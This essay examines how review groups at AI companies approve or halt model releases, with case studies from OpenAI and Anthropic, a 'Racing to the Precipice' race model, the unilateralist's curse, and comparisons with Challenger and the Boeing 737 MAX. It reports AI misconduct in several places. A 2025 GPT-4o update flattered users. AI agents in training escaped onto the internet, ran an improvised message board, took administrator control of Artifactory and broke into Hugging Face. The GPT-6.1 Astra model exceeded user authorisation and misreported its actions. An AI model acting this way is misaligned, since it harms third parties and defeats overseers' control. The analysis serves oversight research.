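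On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank account of its review in May.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not say how many testers there were or how many had doubts. The testers could advise the company but not block the launch, and OpenAI chose to go ahead because of the favourable user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

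By OpenAI's account, the company set aside the testers' doubts because the numbers from a trial with users were favorable. The account does not describe a manager pressuring the testers. Users tend to like flattery, so giving the model to ten times as many people would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. None of the automated tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery.

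Testers with a veto might have stopped the update, but a company that let every vague feeling block a launch would release very little. Doubts shared by several testers could instead trigger a short delay while staff design a test for the suspected problem. OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

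### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more serious failure. Nothing published so far indicates that an executive pressed anyone to ignore the danger. Several groups of employees each saw part of the problem, but the warnings did not reach people who understood what they meant. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

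- May 26: AI agents in training reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a service from which they are supposed only to download software. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using forbidden internet access and an improvised message board.
- June 27: A security tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but advise that the test need not stop.
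- July 5: After the agents' activity has knocked out Artifactory, responders find that it has been under unauthorised administrator control. They take it offline and later rebuild it.
- July 7: The cybersecurity tests resume.
- July 8: Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board.
- July 11 to 13: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 19: OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network, and a day later connects it with the attack.

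The first team saw the warning signs 46 days before the break-in. According to the technical report, the leaders of the early July response did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. If they had known what other employees saw in May and June, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests switched off. More responders would not have solved this unless someone had also been responsible for putting the observations together.

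OpenAI has not said who approved the restart on July 7 or whether anyone objected, and it is unclear which staff had the authority to stop the tests. Restarting two days after discovering such a serious breach looks hasty, but the company had removed the flaw it knew about and may have believed the problem was solved. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that weaknesses in passing on early warnings contributed to the attack, and promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

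Under one of the new rules, staff responding to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because the on-call staff did not think it had to stop. Now anyone who wants a test to continue has to produce evidence that it is harmless, so staff who are unsure should pause it.

Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning could have raised the alarm without any of these employees, but OpenAI was not running them on the tests. Constantin reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may already have reached the level at which OpenAI's rules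 require a pause in development.

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no launch date to prompt a review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the SSC was overseeing the investigation, and the technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety bodies. Neither document mentions whether the SSC heard about the events of May and June before the attack. If it did not, a larger committee could not have done more. If it did and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger, and a committee with more technical expertise might have done better.

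In their outside investigation, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, examined how the models behaved but not which executives or directors knew what. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept its Safety and Security Committee informed and what the committee did in response.

### Reorganisation, dismissals and fear

Managers can also weaken safety reviews without interfering in any particular decision, by changing who does them or what happens to people who speak up. The disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 may be an example. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. The Next Web counted Preparedness as the third safety team OpenAI had disbanded, after one that worked on controlling highly capable AI and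 one that worked on preparing for it.

Nobody seems to have lost a job, so OpenAI may have as many people assessing risks as before. According to The Next Web, the reorganisation could improve their work. A central team may sit too far from the engineers and produce warnings that nobody acts on, whereas a specialist who works beside the engineers can notice a problem early. But outsiders could hold a named team to account for what it had said about a model, and specialists in separate teams may depend on colleagues who want to launch it. They have some protection against this if they report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says they do.

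OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, after the reported break-up. This is some evidence that someone could still stop a model after the change. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, which would have made it unusually easy to argue for caution. A better test will come when a safety specialist objects to a profitable model after a long period without accidents.

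OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn affected fewer people but may have had a stronger effect on those who remained. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment and safety cases. None of them is publicly known to have had a vote on releases, but they produced evidence that reviewers relied on. Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Early in October, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

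The researchers' letter to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council gives a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that:

- Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation, which required close contact with outsiders.
- Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He had coordinated with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
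- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked the company to end this access when it was no longer necessary. The access remained, and when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

They denied leaking a story about less readable models to the press. They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and warned that the company might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

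OpenAI rejected the researchers' version. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust but gave few details. An employer can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and to keep the details private. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired the researchers for misconduct, because it disliked what they were telling METR, or for both reasons.

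The three dismissals can deter other staff even if all of them were justified. A colleague who believes OpenAI may still decide it is safest to tell outside assessors as little as possible, because the line between permitted and forbidden contact is unclear. Clear written rules would help whether or not the dismissals were justified. The fear about METR has not come true so far, since METR is one of the four organisations in the company's assessment pilot, although their access is narrower than Altman promised.

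In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported wider unease at the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

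An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training in order to improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of the staff of two large companies, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Mills describes fears about what executives will do but reports no case of them overruling a safety review. The report is still evidence that many people outside the formal review groups have opinions on whether the models are safe. A company could learn from them by running an anonymous staff poll before each major release and giving the results to the SSC. Employees would not need a vote on the release, and it would be hard to retaliate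 against them for their answers.

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models for internal use, which would avoid many of the dangers of a public launch but also the outside scrutiny it brings. Anthropic's spokesperson raised a similar objection, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Two delays and a cancelled release

Other reviews have delayed releases. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee, which then had four members, had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

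This is the best evidence that a small group can stop a commercial launch at an AI company, at least for a while. It also suggests that a part-time committee can slow a release just by asking a question the company cannot yet answer. Kolter's reference to a final review implies that the committee reviewed some models before their release, but not necessarily that every release needed its consent.

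The testimony gives little else to judge the committee by. Kolter did not name the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted or whether the models became safer in the meantime. The executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked for delays only when they would do the company little harm or when the executives already had doubts. Kolter was also describing a committee that he leads, although a false statement in court would have been risky.

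OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than the previous one on tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. The head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

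The news that OpenAI had scrapped Astra 6.1 came out the day before its annual developer event, an awkward time to lose a new product. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company for the decision but thought that no private company should be making it, because such a company has a financial incentive to release. Jackson also noted that investors had begun to react badly to safety worries, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for caution too, particularly after a summer of incidents involving its agents.

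Testers had concerns about both the 2025 update and GPT-6.1 Astra before their planned release. In 2025, they had only an impression that something was wrong, while every measurement looked favourable. In 2026, they had poor scores on two tests that the company already used, which an executive would have found much harder to dismiss. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack. Either difference could explain why the testers' doubts prevailed in 2026, and neither involves the number of reviewers.

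OpenAI has not disclosed whether Jain, the SAG, Altman or the SSC decided to cancel the rollout, or whether anybody argued for release. The case would be the most important example on record of resistance to pressure if Altman wanted to launch and the SSC refused, but it is weak evidence if Jain recommended cancelling and Altman agreed at once. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but called for a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

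### Size, power and information in these cases

| Case | Reviewers | Their power | Pressure or gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint safety board, size unknown | Approval before release | Microsoft went ahead without approval | Approved afterwards |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers, number unknown | Supplied evidence | About a week for tests | Released on schedule |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers, number unknown | Advice | Favourable user data | Released, then withdrawn |
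| Warnings before the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | On-call staff, number unknown | Unclear | Leaders did not know of earlier signs | Tests continued |
| Delays requested by the SSC, by May 2026 | Four directors | Could delay a release | No pushback, according to Kolter | At least two requests for delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Launch planned for October | Cancelled |

The SSC, the only review group in the table whose size is known, had four members, and it succeeded. One case cannot establish that four is a good number, especially since the SSC could also delay a release, while the testers of 2024 and 2025 could only report what they had found. The joint safety board also had formal power, but Microsoft still ran a test without its approval.

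Information seems to have mattered at least as much as power. In four of the six cases, reviewers received the facts too late, had no time to check them, lacked a suitable test or did not learn what colleagues had already seen. More reviewers with the same information would probably have changed little. The most likely exceptions are the hurried tests of 2024, where more testers could have shared the work, and Toner's request for documents, because a smaller board might not have had a member willing to make it.

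Published cases are a biased sample, so counting them would be misleading. Suppose managers push for a release in 100 reviews, and the reviewers give in 30 times. If half of those 30 cases become public but only a tenth of the other 70 do, outsiders see 15 cases where reviewers gave in and seven where they resisted. They would conclude that reviewers give in about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

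The bias can also work in the other direction, because a company has a reason to publicise a cancelled launch that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about an objection it overruled. If the model then causes no visible harm, nobody investigates. The most effective threats may leave no record, because the reviewer never writes the objection down.

Group size also affects which cases become known. If each insider has a 5% chance of exposing a bad approval, as in the earlier example, groups of twenty would account for about four and a half times as many known failures as groups of three, even if both failed equally often. Someone who relied on news reports would wrongly infer that small groups were much safer.

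The focus on OpenAI also distorts the evidence. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit, the attack on an outside company led to a long technical report, and several former employees have spoken publicly. A company with fewer lawsuits and departures could have worse safety reviews but a better reputation. Companies could allow comparison by publishing, for every major model, how many people reviewed it, how many objected, and whether the release went ahead unchanged.

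## How competition between companies weakens approval

Managers who hurry a safety review are often reacting to another company. That company can put pressure on a review group without knowing the group exists. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch GPT-4o, the model whose testers had nine days, before Google's developer conference in May 2024. They launched it the day before the conference.

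### Less time and costlier delays

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, when they used to have months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A one-week review would miss such a danger no matter how many people read the results. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, which is plausible for dangers it already knows how to test for.

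Frequent launches also leave less time for outside review. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic released new Claude models in September, October and November 2026. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a full Risk Report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. At one launch a month, the next model may be out before the comments arrive. The policy does require a separate analysis for any public model significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed.

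Competition also makes each false block worse for the company. If a model is delayed by two weeks, some customers who would otherwise have waited sign up with a rival and stay there. In the earlier example with nine reviewers and one dangerous model in ten, requiring eight approvals was best if a false approval was 1,000 times as bad as a false block. If competition makes a false block ten times as bad, a false approval is only 100 times as bad as a false block, and requiring seven approvals becomes best. The group then approves 0.4% of dangerous models instead of 0.04%.

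An executive could loosen the rule for this reason in good faith. But much of the added cost is revenue lost to a competitor, which hurts the company and hardly affects the public. Reviewers whose job is to protect the public should probably ignore that lost revenue.

### Clauses about rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks take their rivals' behaviour into account. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must still keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, though this requires little if the rival has almost none.

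Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, set its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Under that test, the same Meta model can count as less dangerous once a competitor has released a dangerous one.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

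Anthropic's earlier safety commitments did not depend on what its rivals did. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that the original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

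In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still hopes to advance the recommendations, but writes in the July 2026 text that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

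Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to AI that can automate research. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, use AI to analyze logs from all critical development work, assess alignment systematically and publish risk reports. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

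This change probably makes it harder for a reviewer to refuse approval. Under the old policy, a reviewer could point to a missing required safeguard. Now the reviewer may have to argue that the remaining risk outweighs the benefits, and an executive can answer that a competitor is about to release something worse. But Anthropic now has to explain its reasoning in public, and has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

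An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic still commits to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| | Every close competitor has strong safeguards | At least one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No close competitors, so this case cannot arise | No close competitors, so this case cannot arise |
| Anthropic is not clearly ahead | Delay until its safeguards match theirs | No commitment to delay |

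If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it commits to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has not committed to delay in the dangerous case, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Under the two companies' rules, uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but can free Anthropic from having to delay. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its safeguards. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know which case applies.

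### The argument that refusing achieves nothing

An executive who wants to release a model can argue that doing so adds little risk because rivals will deploy similar models anyway. When Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, it needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

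The argument that a release adds no risk can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five companies have models that could each help an attacker build the same weapon, and the chance of an attack is 10% if at least one model is available. Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds nothing, because the attacker would use one of the other four. The public still faces a 10% chance of attack, but none of the five marginal risk estimates includes it. Committee members in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's vote-buying model sell their votes cheaply for a similar reason, since they expect the proposal to pass anyway.

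The argument that refusing to deploy is pointless is much weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, because one company's escaped model doesn't make another's harmless. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of an escape, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, and a company that refuses to deploy lowers that chance by nearly 2 percentage points. A review group should therefore ask which danger an executive has in mind before accepting the argument.

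### More teams in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

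If nobody knows how capable any team is, every team chooses

s = μ / (n × e),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, three run a 33% risk of disaster and five run a 60% risk. But if e falls to 0.2, even five teams take full precautions. Making defeat less painful can therefore do as much as removing competitors.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one with a lead of 0.1 chooses only 0.2. Extra teams usually shrink the lead and so reduce caution. Similarly, the commitment to delay in Anthropic's appendix lasts only as long as the company's lead.

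Adding teams can sometimes make the winner safer if each team knows only its own capability and cares little about losing, because the best of many teams is likely to be very capable and can take more precautions and still win. The race model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and can recover from a late launch. It is more useful for showing the direction of the pressure than for estimating the size of the risk.

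### When any one company can release

Even companies that are not racing can release a bad model by honest mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is far too optimistic.

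An industry works like a review group in which any one reviewer can approve. If five companies independently judge whether a dangerous kind of model is safe, and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Adding vetoes inside each company has the opposite effect to adding companies:

| Companies | One reviewer in each | Two reviewers with vetoes in each |
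|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |

The table assumes that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If ten companies have two such reviewers each, the chance that at least one company releases the model is about the same as for one company with a single reviewer.

Extra reviewers at careful companies achieve little if another company is careless. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of misjudging the model and a fifth has a 30% chance, with independent errors. The chance that at least one releases it is 33%. Making the four careful companies perfect would only lower this to 30%, but reducing the careless company's error rate to 10% would lower it to 14%.

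Correlated errors make vetoes within a company less useful, but they reduce the chance that at least one company releases the model. If all five companies relied on the same test and were always wrong together, that chance would be 10% instead of 41%. However, in that 10% of cases, all five would release the model at once. Correlated errors are therefore better only if a single release causes most of the damage, as it might if a company published the model's files, which nobody could then recall.

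Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, follow the group's decision, or hold themselves to a stricter standard before acting alone. AI companies may find the first two difficult. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but noted that some kinds of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

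### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays that no competitor had forced on the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Models already on sale stayed available.

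Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading can't show what caused the rise, but it gives executives less reason to assume that investors will always punish a delay.

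The pause is good evidence that competition does not always override caution, though it also fits the race model fairly well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader can give up some of its lead to be cautious. A company in third place might not have paused. Anthropic has also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time.

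The announcement also gives a rough idea of how much competition limits caution. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that improves AI capabilities. For legislation that would bind every company, Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is significantly more powerful. He is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if rivals must too, although Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait a trial and could lengthen it.

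Amodei (2026) also believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. Strong review groups could spread in the same way if companies published how theirs work. But Amodei concedes that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

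### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

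According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and says that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively. A shared limit would remove much of that disadvantage, because a reviewer who refused a model above the limit would no longer send customers to a rival that was free to launch one. It would also weaken the argument that someone else will release the model anyway.

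The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it, though OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a starting point, but a limit that companies can raise whenever they feel more confident may not restrain one that is already confident.

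The risk also depends on who judges the safeguards. If each of the five companies in the earlier example judged its own, the chance of a bad release would still be 41%. If a shared body made a single judgement for all five and was wrong 10% of the time, the chance would be 10%, and several independent vetoes within that body could reduce it further. But anyone who captured the body could get approval for the whole industry.

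Publishing capability scores before the limits are binding could also backfire. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how capable they are than when nobody knows. A company that sees a rival's score just behind its own may shorten its tests, although AI companies already learn a lot about one another from public releases.

### Whether more reviewers resist the pressure

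A larger group resists competitive pressure well if the pressure affects each reviewer separately. Suppose a rival's launch raises each reviewer's chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model from 30% to 50%. If every reviewer has a veto, a group of three then approves 12.5% of dangerous models, up from 2.7%, while a group of nine approves only 0.2%. But competition often influences reviewers through one argument they all hear at the same meeting, such as the claim that a rival will launch anyway, and adding reviewers does little to prevent errors that share a cause.

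Requiring approval from Anthropic's board and the Trust offers limited protection against this argument if both rely on the company's own account of its competitors. Executives know more about rival products than part-time trustees do, and they have more to gain from describing those rivals as close and careless.

Informing more employees only partly helps. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These employees may notice a weak argument, but many presumably own shares and would lose money if a competitor got ahead.

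Outside reviewers have less of a stake in which company wins. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, as well as teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. But it requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or if the Trust asks for one. The review may also finish after the board has decided, though Anthropic hopes to change that.

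METR has assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to check one company's claims about the other's safeguards, but only if both companies let it use what it learned at one when assessing the other. A single assessor with that permission would probably test the claim that a rival is careless better than several extra directors who had heard it only from their own chief executive.

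## What reviews in spaceflight, aviation, medicine, courts and company boards show

AI companies have reviewed dangerous models for only a few years and publish little about how they do it. Investigators of failed approvals in spaceflight and aviation have had sworn testimony and internal documents, and researchers have compared company boards and juries of different sizes for decades. None of these groups had quite the same job as people who review an AI model, so each comparison only partly applies.

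### Challenger: 34 people on the call, four deciding

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that the seals might not work in the cold. On the coldest earlier flight, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first of the two seals in a joint. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

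The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed 34 participants in the final telephone conference between Thiokol and NASA on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend a launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and anyone who wanted to launch on time needed the company to withdraw its objection.

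Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Around ten engineers and four managers were in the room. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of it. The most senior manager then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided to recommend launching and did not poll the engineers. When they rejoined the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

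If each of the fourteen people in that room had held a veto, Boisjoly or Thompson could have stopped the launch. By Boisjoly's account, a majority vote might well have stopped it too. The other people on the call added little protection, because the launch depended on what Thiokol's managers recommended. Their silence may have helped the launch go ahead, because NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, believed the position was unanimous. A company could avoid mistaking silence for agreement by asking each reviewer by name for an answer and passing on all the answers.

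The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The senior manager testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, and that evening he felt it had to prove they would fail. The engineers couldn't do that, because they had little data and earlier flights had survived. Suppose every reviewer thinks a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Whether there are nine of them or ten, they will refuse the model if the developer has to prove it safe, but may approve it if they have to prove it dangerous.

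The warning also did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Late that night, two Marshall managers telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the seals, because one of them considered the matter settled at his own level. Four senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit.

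### How NASA came to accept the risk

Engineers had worried for years about the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. In 1985, after one flight came back with a damaged backup seal, Marshall's booster manager placed a formal hold on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for Challenger's last launch did not know about either. NASA's readiness review had four levels, beginning with written certificates from the contractors, but the papers for that flight did not mention the problem at any level. Each level relied on what the level below had reported, so four reviews gave little more protection than one.

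The Presidential Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol managers at first did not see the faulty joint as a problem, then left it unrepaired, and finally accepted it as one of the risks of flying. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find unexpected damage, study it, and conclude that the seals still had a safety margin, and the shuttle would fly again. When it came back safely, they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next, slightly worse damage against it. In Vaughan's account, most of those involved were following NASA's rules and did not think they were gambling.

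The commission put more blame on individual managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the commission held that they knew or should have known the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials. If so, giving more people direct access to the data would have helped. But if Vaughan is right, extra reviewers who had worked on the same flights would probably have shared the same habits. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan, because the chart he presented that night also set out the reasons, which he had accepted, for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

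On the eve of the launch, the booster manager pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. But if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights would still happen 38% of the time. Two dozen model releases without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the next one will be safe, especially if the next model is more capable. To avoid treating past successes as proof of safety, a company could set its limits in writing before the first release and include a reviewer who had no part in the earlier approvals.

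NASA approved its own launches without an outside licensing body, so it resembles an AI company more than an aircraft or drug maker does. But the people most at risk were seven astronauts, while a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it. NASA's engineers could also inspect the recovered boosters for damage after each flight, whereas an AI company may never learn how close a model came to causing harm.

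### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can use it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit acting for the FAA had 1,500. Boeing therefore employed about 97% of this large review group.

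In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed the members of this unit. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports them. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive stressed that 97% understood how to make a report, but some were evidently still afraid to do so.

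At a rate of 39%, nine reviewers picked at random would almost always include someone who had felt no pressure, which favours a large group if each member has a veto. But much of the pressure on the MAX affected everyone at once. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule, and the chief project engineer received stock options for keeping to it.

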